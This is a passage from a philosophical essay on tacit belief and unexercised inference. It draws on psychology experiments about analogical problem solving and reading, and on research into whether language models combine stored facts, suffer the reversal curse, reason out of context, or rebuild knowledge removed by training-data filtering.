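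One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Each ray is harmless to the tissue it passes through, and together they are strong enough to destroy the tumour. When 50 students tried the problem with no story to help them, only four thought of this.

In the story, a general needs his whole army to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all of them are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off the explosives. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. Among students who were told that the story might give them hints and who could reread it while they worked, 76 per cent produced at least part of the solution. Another group read a version in which the general divides his army to put on a parade that the whole country can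 see. The troops move in exactly the same way, but the general's problem is less like the doctor's, and only 49 per cent of this group found the solution.

The most relevant experiment involved 27 students who thought they were taking part in a study of story recall, followed by one of problem solving. They memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, then tried the tumour problem after a short break. Twelve were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of them found the solution. Only 3 of the other 15 did. Two of these three gave incomplete answers and reported that they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unprompted.

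The groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 short statements. Students who got the hint recalled about 32 of them, and those who didn't recalled about 34.

They then removed the irrelevant stories to make the connection easier to notice. They also had some students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes, stop to study and recall the fortress story, and return to the problem. When they returned to it, 35 per cent of these students found the solution before anyone suggested using the story, and another 30 per cent found it after the suggestion. The results were similar for students who read the story first.

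These results are a problem for the view that a stored solution functions as a belief before the person has connected it with the problem. A student who believed that converging weak rays would destroy the tumour would presumably have written that down. The students without the hint wanted an answer and remembered the story well, yet most got no visible help from it.

The results also make it harder to use effort to decide what counts as belief. Both groups had about the same story in memory, but most students missed the connection without a hint, and nearly all made it when one extra sentence in the instructions provided one. How easily a person can reach a conclusion therefore depends on her situation as well as on what she remembers. Someone who says that we believe whatever we could easily infer must say whether that includes conclusions we would reach only with a hint.

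But the students had to find an analogy rather than make a deduction. "Every mule is sterile" and "this is a mule" entail that the animal is sterile, whereas a story about an army entails nothing about rays. Like the factors of Cynthia's number, the answer to their problem is hard to find and fairly easy to check. We therefore cannot infer from their failures how often people miss a one-step deduction.

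People can also use a hint without knowing it. Gick and Holyoak contrast their results with a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two strings that hung too far apart to hold at once. When the experimenter brushed against a string, apparently by accident, and set it swinging, many people thought of tying a weight to one string to make a pendulum. Few of them reported that the swinging string had given them the idea, whereas most of the students who solved the tumour problem said that they had used the story. Maier's result fits the claim, made by some defenders of the strict view, that we draw many inferences without noticing.

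### What makes people notice

Later studies confirmed that people often miss the connection. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and again found that people with a hint did significantly better. She compares the task to remembering to carry out an intention, which Ben had trouble doing on his way to the closed bridge.

*Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) looked for ways to help people apply the general's plan to the tumour. One obvious way is to state the principle behind the plan. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people rarely applied the principle to the tumour unprompted, even when the experimenter had stated it outright or drawn a diagram of it. They could accept the principle without applying it, as Lewis Carroll's Tortoise does.

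Reading two stories worked better. The second was about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw their buckets of water at the same time. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) found that the benefit depended on comparing the stories. Some students wrote down how the two situations were alike, and then everyone tried the tumour problem, either immediately or, in a second experiment, after a delay filled with unrelated tasks.

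| When students tried the problem | Compared the stories? | Solved it before the hint | Solved it in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Yes | 47% | 68% |
| Immediately | No | 16% | 74% |
| After half an hour | Yes | 11% | 71% |
| After half an hour | No | 10% | 58% |
| After a week | Yes | 7% | 47% |
| After a week | No | 6% | 38% |

When students tried the problem immediately, comparing the stories made them about three times as likely to solve it without a hint, but no more likely to have solved it by the end, after a hint. The comparison apparently helped them notice that the stories were relevant. This advantage disappeared when students first spent half an hour on a questionnaire for another study. Their success rate before the hint was then no better than the roughly 10 per cent expected of people who had read no story, although most could still use the stories once told to.

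The hint helped less in another group, where 20 students read one relevant story and one irrelevant one without comparing them. It raised the proportion who found the solution only from 25 to 30 per cent. The 92 per cent in the 1980 experiment came from 12 people who had just memorised the story, so it is a poor guide to what people can generally do with a reminder. People can also find the solution without a hint after a delay. Catrambone and Holyoak increased unprompted success, even after a week and a change of setting, by using three stories, detailed questions about what they had in common, and a slightly reworded problem. Twenty years later, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) still called comparing examples the best-established way to get people to apply a solution to a new problem.

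A fragmentation theorist would expect much of this. The students had learned the stories in one setting and needed them in another, and the change made the information harder to use but did not erase it. But each student had only one problem to solve, so the experiments could not show whether a single reminder would correct several mistakes.

### Whether a hint adds evidence

Psychologists often study retrieval by comparing people who have a hint with people who do not. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe this method and distinguish retrieval from working out how an old problem corresponds to a new one. If the hint only helps people retrieve what they already have, then the students without it had the same evidence and failed to use it, like Aristotle's man.

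One can reply that the hint is itself evidence. A student who reads that one of the stories may help has learned something from someone who should know, and the other students have not been told it. The two groups then differ in their evidence as well as in how they use it, so the experiment does not show people with the same evidence reaching different conclusions.

In a comparison group from the 1980 study, ten students read only the story about the twins and then received the same suggestion to use what they had read. One had solved the tumour problem before reading the story, and none of the other nine solved it afterwards. So the hint does not reveal the solution by itself. But it could still be a piece of evidence that is useless without another, as each premise about the mule is.

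We can separate evidence about where to look from evidence that a solution is right by using Thomas Kelly's test of when a person would give up a belief. Suppose a student uses the hint, sees that weak rays could converge on the tumour, and then hears that the hint was a printing error. She has no reason to abandon her solution, because she can see from the description of the rays why it should work. The hint helped her find the solution but did not support it. A student who copied the general's plan only because the experimenter had recommended the story would be relying on the hint to support her solution, and should reconsider it on learning of the error.

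Category names are harder to classify. A student with a faint memory of "cannon" might not trust it until she sees "weapons" in her booklet and learns that the list contained a weapon. She heard that category name on the recording, but if she has forgotten it, the booklet restores a piece of evidence as well as prompting her memory. The correction for guessing rules out lucky guesses by students who knew nothing, but it does not separate a word that comes back because of the cue from one that the student now has better reason to trust.

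The reply undermines the claim that a hint releases knowledge people already had, but it does not show that people with a hint succeed merely because they have better evidence for their answer. Gick and Holyoak suggest that a hint may lead people to think of the story in a more abstract way, which would be new thinking. They also point out that students with a hint could try each of the three stories in turn, whereas in everyday life almost anything in memory might be relevant. Unlike a category name, which can bring back a word the student has already learned, the hint about the story led students to put together a solution that, as far as anyone can tell, they had never had.

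A friend who tells the man "Think about what you know about mules" gives him no new fact about the animal, and he would not cite her remark as a reason for thinking it sterile. But if he then changes his mind, this shows only that he was close to the conclusion, which all five views accept, and not that he already believed it. Anyone who says he was in a position to know must also decide whether he would still have been in that position with nobody there to help him.

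### What readers infer without being asked

Reading offers a better test of small, obvious inferences, since people make them constantly as they read and don't need to be told that one sentence is relevant to the next. In *Inference During Reading* (1992), the psychologists Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed that readers automatically make only the inferences they need to connect a sentence with its neighbours and those that rest on information they can retrieve quickly and easily. Other inferences depend on the reader having a particular purpose.

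In one sentence from McKoon and Ratcliff's earlier work, an actress falls from the fourteenth storey of a building. Anyone would say, if asked, that she probably died. To find out whether readers had drawn that conclusion while reading, McKoon and Ratcliff showed them the word "dead" and asked whether it had appeared in the text. Readers who had inferred her death should find it harder to say no. The results suggested that readers had formed at most a vague idea that something bad had happened.

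This is a problem for the claim that people have drawn every conclusion they would find obvious, and it fits Audi's distinction between having a belief and being ready to form one. It does not refute the dispositional account, because on that account a reader who would be astonished to see the actress at breakfast in the next chapter may already count as believing that she is dead. McKoon and Ratcliff also use effort differently from the core account. They use it to predict which inferences people will make, and such a prediction can be right even if effort has nothing to do with what belief is.

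Other psychologists think readers draw more inferences than McKoon and Ratcliff claim. Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso argued in 1994 that people who read for understanding also routinely work out why events happen and what the characters are trying to achieve. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because the test word can prompt the inference. A reader who sees "dead" may think back to the fall and only then conclude that the actress died.

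## Language models that store two facts and fail to combine them

Researchers have more control over a language model than over a human reader, because they cannot know everything the reader had worked out before the experiment. They can invent two facts, train the model on each one separately, check that it has learned both, and then ask a question that requires both. They can also examine what happens inside the model while it answers.

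A language model predicts how a text will continue, one word or part of a word at a time. It contains billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit the training texts well. A model trained on enough text about the programming language Scala will continue "The creator of Scala is" with "Martin Odersky". It has no list of sentences to look this up in, and has the fact only in the sense that its weights lead from "Scala" to "Martin Odersky". Nearly all current models are transformers, which produce each new word by passing the text through a stack of layers, from bottom to top.

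When a model has to answer immediately, it has only one pass through its layers to find the answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it makes a new pass for every word, and the words it has already written become part of its input. Latent reasoning is reasoning a model does within its layers, without writing any steps.

### One question, answered in two ways

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models that a fictional character called Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. This is a two-hop question, because answering it requires combining two separately known facts through a shared middle item, in this case Hay. In Aristotle's example the middle item is the kind "mule", which connects the animal in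 the field with sterility.

A model that may write out its steps can proceed like this:

1. It retrieves the name of Russ's spouse and writes that Russ is married to Hay.
2. The name "Hay" is now part of the text. The model starts again from the bottom layer and retrieves Hay's birthplace, just as it would if someone had asked where Hay was born.

A model that has to answer at once must do both things in one trip:

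1. Its lower layers turn "Russ's spouse" into an internal representation of Hay.
2. Its upper layers use that representation to retrieve Showing before the trip ends.

### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 trios like Russ, Hay and Showing and used them to fine-tune, or further train, four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They put every question and answer in 30 different wordings so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. For 450 of the trios, the training material also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

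All four models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability each model gave to any answer. The right city was about as probable as the answer to a random other question, so these models did not have even a vague idea of where Russ's spouse was born.

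When both facts appeared in the same training document, however, Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly at once. It also did so without fine-tuning when the researchers put the two facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other trios. But the success with shared documents may not involve reasoning at the time of the question. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model trained on one document about Russ, Hay and Showing can learn to link Russ directly to Showing.

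Llama had no such shortcut when it had learned one of the facts in its original training, or pretraining. The researchers taught it, for example, that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of what it had just learned about the fictional people and about 65 per cent of the relevant facts about the real world. It immediately gave the right answer to about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have scored about 65 per cent, so it combined them a little less than a third of the time. But nobody had written about the creator of Nadia's favourite language, so Llama cannot have memorised the answers and must have worked out at least some of them.

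### Why a stored fact can be out of reach

One explanation is that a model may store its facts in the wrong order. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that a transformer keeps a fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose it stores Russ's marriage to Hay in the twentieth layer and Hay's birthplace in the tenth. By the time it has retrieved Hay, it has passed the layer that stores the birthplace and cannot go back.

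A model may also need the same fact at different steps in different questions. Hay's birthplace is the last step in finding where Russ's spouse was born, but the first step in finding which river runs through the city where Hay was born. To answer both questions without writing out the steps, a model might need one copy of the fact in its upper layers and another in its lower ones. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this idea by comparing how much transformers of different sizes can learn. The results fit the hypothesis that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it can write out the steps.

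The order of storage cannot be the whole explanation. If a model stored its facts evenly across its layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, so it should get about half of the answers right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order on Llama by training only its lower layers on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces. Its answers were still close to chance.

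The suspected cause of the failure is the form in which the model holds the item linking the two facts. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the name "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to the name "Hay" in a text. The internal state that makes it produce the name may be useless for looking anything up. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model's output then becomes its input.

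Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in a small transformer that they trained from scratch on invented symbols. They taught it many single facts but used only some of them in two-hop training questions. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions correctly if the fact needed for the last step had also been the last step in some of its training questions. It always failed if it had been trained on that fact only in isolation, even though its lower layers had found the middle item. Zhang and colleagues explain that the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact.

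If this is right, teaching the upper layers the same facts again should help. Zhang and colleagues did this by feeding those layers internal representations instead of words, without showing the model any more two-hop questions. The model then did much better on the questions it had been failing. A looped design, which sends the model's internal results back through the same layers, also solved the problem, because the model could use facts stored for the start of the first pass again on the second.

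Researchers can sometimes find the middle item in a model that does not use it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a similar model and, for one group of facts, could read the middle item from its internal state 92 per cent of the time, at a stage when the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions. So showing that a model has reached the middle item does not show that it has drawn the conclusion.

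A better test is to change the model's representation of the middle item and see whether the answer changes. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, using looped models that had learned to follow long chains of stored facts. When they replaced the representation of one middle item with that of another, the model continued from the new item and gave a different final answer. When they substituted a representation of the same item that the model had reached by another route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. These models therefore use the intermediate result, although they never write it down.

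### What practice can teach

It is less clear whether models learn to combine facts in general or only the facts they have practised combining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a job and a friend. A small model recalled 97 per cent of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1 per cent of the questions that required combining facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

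Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding statements to the pretraining material that combined facts about some of these people. The best one raised the model's score to 76 per cent on two-hop questions about people in this group whose questions had not been used in fine-tuning. The score for people outside the group stayed at about 1 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model had learned associations about particular people, not a method it could apply to others.

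Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, showed that small models can learn to answer questions that combine facts in new ways, but that the amount of training needed grows quickly with the number of steps. Their model needed about 20,000 examples to learn two-hop questions, ten times as many for three-hop questions and a hundred times as many for four-hop questions. It worked through the chain of facts layer by layer, and Yao and colleagues give a theoretical argument that longer chains require more layers. They tested it on new questions built from facts that had probably appeared in other training questions, which may be why it succeeded where the model of Karmim and colleagues failed.

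Writing out the intermediate steps avoids most of this difficulty. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers (2026)* describes a single-layer transformer that could in theory answer questions requiring any number of steps by writing out each one. Without written steps, it would need either a much wider layer or much longer internal representations of words, with a length that grows with *R<sup>k</sup>*, where *R* is the number of relations, such as "spouse" or "birthplace", and *k* is the number of steps. For ten relations and four steps, *R<sup>k</sup>* is 10,000.

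### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can also fail to use a single fact. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that started from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. A model trained on the statement that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time* might correctly answer who she is, yet fail to name the film's director. Jack had the same trouble when he knew that Beatrice Ogden lived in 23-H but could not name the person in 23-H.

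Later work explains why training produces this result. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse (2026)* points out that a model that reads "A is B" from left to right is trained to predict B from A but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge (2026)* proves, for a simplified model, that training only on forward statements leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero.

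Training a model to fill in words hidden at either end of a sentence can reduce its failure to answer reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with facts about fictional celebrities. After ordinary training, Gemma 3 could answer almost none of the reversed questions. After training with hidden words, it answered 45 per cent of them, and BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, answered 86 per cent. But if the researchers never hid the name at the start of the statement, both scores fell to zero.

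Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a model's internal state when it answered a question with its state when it answered the reversed question. In Gemma, the two states looked no more related than the states for two unrelated facts. The researchers tested only for simple connections, so a more complicated one may exist. On this evidence, the model is like someone with an ordinary phone book and a reverse one, who would have to correct both if a number changed.

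### Real facts and newer models

Tests with real facts show rapid progress in latent reasoning, although the results with invented facts might suggest that ordinary language models can't do it. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked several models questions that required combining two or three facts, and made them answer without writing any steps.

| Model | Two-hop questions answered correctly | Three-hop questions answered correctly |
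|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The oldest and newest of these models are less than three years apart. Informal tests suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can often, but not reliably, combine four or five facts in this way.

Scores on real facts are harder to interpret than scores on invented ones. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model may have seen Yoko Ono's name near the song's title so often that it can answer without first identifying John Lennon as the performer. This shortcut becomes less likely with each added step, because far fewer texts will mention any particular combination. Memory alone is therefore unlikely to account for Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions.

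A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the model may have failed to combine the facts or may not know one of them. *Omanic (2026)*, a set of questions that researchers have broken down into single steps, helps separate these two failures. When models answered all the single-step questions for a combined question correctly, they got the combined question right only about 60 per cent of the time if they answered directly.

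Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a simpler test that did not require the models to have stored any facts. He trained 64 models of several designs, with up to 8 billion weights, and gave them a prompt of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave the birth years of three people. Three more each introduced a new person as born in the same year as someone already mentioned. The last was a question about the birth year of one of these new people.

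A model that picked one of the three years at random would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. The largest transformers scored about 50 per cent, and every other kind of model was within five points of chance. Most of the transformers' advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed about a page of unrelated text into the prompt. Yet all the models he reports on were almost always right when he left out the unrelated text and asked for a birth year that the prompt stated directly.

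The location of a model's stored facts cannot explain this failure, because the prompt contained everything the model needed. The models were like the student who knew that a sentence was true but couldn't see what followed from it. Allen-Zhu recommends a similar remedy: including plenty of examples of reasoning early in pretraining. He tested models straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which did better than chance with facts in the prompt, is about the same size as those models but has had far more training.

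### Whether the model knows where Russ's spouse was born

Even if these models have no beliefs, we can still ask what information they have. We did the same with Bernard Williams's machine, which stored the train and bus times but had never compared them.

The strict view gives the simplest account of the invented facts. GPT-4o has learned whom Russ married and where Hay was born, but it has not concluded anything about where Russ's spouse was born, so it does not know this until it writes out the steps. The view is harder to apply to Llama's correct answers about Nadia, which involved no written inference. Its defenders must count the process inside the layers as an inference, much as they did when the expert identified the woodpecker at a glance. The substitution experiments give them a reason to do so for the looped models, where the answer depended on the middle item as a conclusion depends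 on its premises.

The core account of tacit belief implies that a model that has stored both facts already has the conclusion, because it follows in one easy step. A defender could say that the step is easy only if we let the model write it down, just as we allow a person a moment to think. But we credited the farmer with a tacit belief about Bess because she acted on it without working anything out. Llama and Qwen assigned the right city about the same probability as a random answer, so if they had the conclusion, it had no detectable influence on their answers. A dispositionalist can therefore deny that they had it, though the case is less clear for a model that usually writes out its steps unprompted.

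Elga and Rayo's access tables describe the models well. GPT-4o's table would list Showing as available for the question about Hay. It would list Showing as available for the question about Russ's spouse only if the model may write out its steps. The experiments also bear on Norby's complaint that fragments explain nothing, because Zhang and colleagues worked out which layers could use which facts and correctly predicted that training the upper layers would help. Norby could reply that the facts about the layers fully explain this result without any mention of fragments. A further difficulty for appealing to fragments is that Allen-Zhu's models failed when all the facts were in one short prompt, where nothing obvious separated them.

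If knowledge is a capacity, we have to decide again whether it includes being able to work something out. The experiments make this choice harder to avoid, because we can take a model from near-perfect recall to chance by changing the question and forbidding written steps. It is more informative to say that the model is in a position to know where Russ's spouse was born if it may write a sentence first, but not if it must answer at once. We had to say something similar about the technician, who could work out how the last switch was set if he had time and a pencil.

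According to Aristotle, the man only has to consider his two premises together to draw the conclusion. Allen-Zhu's models still mostly guessed when a single short prompt contained both premises, so they needed something more. The man also has to give up his belief that his animal is pregnant before he can accept that it is sterile, whereas none of these experiments taught a model a false conclusion that it would have to abandon. When GPT-4o names the wrong city, its answer is more like a guess than a false belief.

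Letting a model write out its steps also differs from giving a person a hint. The students who read that one of the stories might help them with the tumour problem learned something from the experimenter, whereas GPT-4o gets the name "Hay" from its own weights, and writing it down gives the model another pass through its layers. The man in the field can think "that's a mule" and then "so it can't be pregnant" without writing or saying anything, because he can start a new thought from the one he has just had.

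## Language models that reach conclusions no training document states

GPT-4o had to write out a step before it could combine two facts about Russ and his spouse. But two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could combine thousands of facts from their training into a conclusion that no training document stated, without writing anything first. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned the models on distances between familiar cities and a place they called "City 50337". One document put it 16,900 km from Sydney. When they later asked what City 50337 was, with none of the distances in the prompt, a model could answer that it was Paris, and could also name its country and a common dish there.

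Each distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross in two places, and a third circle shows which one is right. Together the documents were enough to identify Paris, although each one alone fitted many other places.

This is out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence appears in training and not in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues call it *inductive* because the model has to draw one conclusion from many separate observations.

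### The Paris experiment

Each model learned about five hidden cities at once (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with about 5,000 examples for each. Some examples gave compass directions instead of distances. The researchers used known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the name of a nearby city would not reveal the answer. They also altered each distance by up to 200 km, so that it would not match a figure the model had memorized.

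GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56 per cent of the time. A model might say "Paris" whatever the question because Paris is famous, so the researchers also measured how often it gave each city's name across questions about all five codenames. Averaged over the five cities, that baseline cannot exceed 20 per cent. Another question listed five dishes, four of them from countries close to the correct country, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct dish an average probability of 57 per cent.

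Four other tasks had the same design.

| Task | What each training document showed | What the model had to work out | How GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The rule, such as "add 14" | Defined most of the simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
| Coins | The result of one flip | The coin's bias | Often told which way a coin was biased, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
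| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poorly, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value an average probability of 80 per cent |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. (The researchers did not train GPT-4 on the functions task.)

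One result with the coins makes it hard to say what the models had concluded. Some models saw flips of a coin that landed heads 70 per cent of the time, and others saw flips of an 80 per cent coin. Telling these apart with 90 per cent reliability takes at least 122 flips. Asked which bias their coin had, all the models favoured 80 per cent, so half of them were wrong. But the models that had seen the 80 per cent coin favoured it more strongly. From the probabilities alone, the researchers could identify the coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4, so the models had picked up information about the coin that their answers did not reveal.

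The city results also depended on the choice of cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the researchers added distances to other places in Turkey. They attribute this to a strong bias towards well-known cities, and chose famous ones to avoid it. The distances ruled out Istanbul, much as the man's two premises ruled out a foal, but the model's prior expectation outweighed them. The 56 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would identify an obscure place.

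### Why training connects some facts and leaves others apart

The Paris and Russ results probably differ because only the conclusion about Paris helps with the training task. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can use what it has already learned about Paris to predict the city's distance from any other, so training favours that solution. But working out where Russ's spouse was born does not help a model predict either the sentence about his marriage or the one about Hay's birthplace.

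The results of Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* fit this explanation. They taught Llama 2 the birth years of invented people, and separately taught it that certain others were born in the same year as one of them. The model gave the correct birth years for these others 5 per cent of the time, no better than random guessing. Placing the two facts side by side in training raised the score only to 6 per cent, while placing them in the prompt raised it to 100 per cent. With the hidden cities, training worked better than prompting. GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and did not let it write out its reasoning.

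A model may also store a fact in a form it cannot use to make new inferences. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took facts that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal. They then taught the models that Paris goes with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra, without mentioning continents, and asked which animals went with places they had left out. To answer "crab" for Munich, a model must use something it already knew that Munich and Paris have in common.

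Mehri and Schütze call facts that support such generalisation *active*, and facts that a model can only recall *inert*. They tested 11 models on 70 sets of facts. Before the new training, they measured how accurately a simple weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state for "Paris" picked out the city's continent. Within each model, this measure's correlation with later success was between 0.87 and 0.92, and it remained strong when they controlled for how well the model recalled the facts. Two facts that a model recalls equally well can differ in what the model can do with them, which is awkward for the core account of tacit belief, because that account treats stored facts alike and counts their easy consequences as believed.

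### Whether the model had the answer before anyone asked

A model would give the same answer, "Paris", whether it identified the city during training or stored the distances and worked out the answer when asked. On Audi's distinction, the first model already has something like a dispositional belief before the question. The second has at most a disposition to believe, like a computer that has stored numbers but not yet added them. The strict view separates the two cases in the same way, because it depends on whether the inference has already been made.

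Treutlein and colleagues think the models probably identified the city during training. They argue that GPT-3.5 could not identify the city when the distances were in its prompt, so it is unlikely to recall the distances from its weights and work out the city in a single pass through its layers. This is good evidence against the view that the models stored only a list of distances and worked out the city when asked. But the prompt contained at most 200 examples, while training contained thousands. Training might also have left the model with something between a list of distances and the name of a city.

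Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated several of these tasks with Gemma 3 and found that fine-tuning often amounted to adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. They then kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a vector, which they added wherever the codename appeared. This was often enough for the model to answer questions about what the codename stood for, although the results were weaker for hidden cities than for other tasks. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the relevant concept and that training finds a vector that steers towards it.

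If that is right, training combines the evidence. A decisive test would transfer what training had added for City 50337 to a copy of the model that had never seen the distances. If the copy also answered "Paris", it could not be working that out from stored distances. Wang and colleagues came close to this test with the function 3*x* + 2. They extracted the vector from a fine-tuned model and added it to the original model, which could then answer questions about the function, though less reliably.

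But the learned vector may not simply make the codename another name for Paris. Wang and colleagues compared learned vectors with the difference between the model's internal states for a codename and for the thing it stood for, and found little similarity. In the original experiment, GPT-3.5's distance estimates were off by an average of 283 km for distant cities, but were worse for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble producing distances shorter than any in its fine-tuning data. Whatever the cause, the model could name the city but did not use that information well for every question about it, which is what Elga and Rayo would expect.

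The model could also have learned where City 50337 is without identifying it as Paris, just as a sailor can know a port's latitude and longitude without realising which port it is. On a dispositional account, there is a good case for saying that the model has a belief about the city's position before anyone asks for its name, because the position already guides the model's predictions about new cities, as the farmer's belief about Bess guides where the farmer leaves her. The case for saying that it already believes the city is Paris is weaker, and depends on whether naming the city takes a further step that the model completes only when someone asks.

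In some experiments, the model must have drawn the inference after training. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training included no examples of their answers. The researchers then put such examples in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked it for its name. To answer correctly, it needed abduction, or inference to the best explanation. If its earlier answers were in German, for example, the best explanation was that it was Pangolin. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin but struggled with the other two, and examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to say "Axolotl". It cannot have reached the conclusion about Pangolin in training, because the German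 answers appeared only in the prompt.

Models can also learn to do more of the inference when they are asked a question. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained models to write out reasoning about what they had learned earlier, and the models combined facts they had met separately in training. They did about as well on unfamiliar kinds of facts as on the kind they had practised with. On the strict view, these models did not have the conclusions until they wrote out the reasoning.

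A model may reach a conclusion during training without inferring it in Boghossian's sense. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the mechanism that lets models draw correct implications from new facts also produces false ones. According to them, models learn to associate concepts that occur together, whether or not one is a reason for the other. Such a model resembles the gloomy man, whose thoughts about mules happened to cause a true belief. The Paris experiment is less open to this objection because many different distances had to fit a single place, and a coincidental association would not usually predict new distances.

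### Removing a statement and leaving the evidence

Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a developer could keep a model ignorant of something dangerous by deleting every statement of it from the training texts, since the model might still piece it together from hints in other documents. In their experiment, the name of the city represents the deleted fact, and the distances represent the hints.

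In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch and filtered material related to a hazardous area of biology out of the training text for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about that area but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also stayed ignorant through far more retraining than models with the safeguards that developers usually add after training. They could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

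The low scores suggest that these models did not reconstruct much of the missing knowledge from what remained. But O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than risk removing too little. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a long list, about 8 per cent of the main training set, so it probably removed many of the hints along with the explicit statements. Treutlein and colleagues worried about a developer who deletes only the explicit statements. The filtered models were also small by current standards, and GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at drawing conclusions from scattered evidence.

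In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the gap grew with model size. A modest amount of further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability.

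On one test, however, filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they got larger. Their gain was about 36 per cent of that of unfiltered models, with a plausible range of 13 to 60 per cent. This filter had left in similar proteins from other organisms, so the models could learn something about the missing proteins from those. This is closer to generalising from similar cases than to deducing a deleted fact, but it shows that removing a topic does not remove all the evidence about it.

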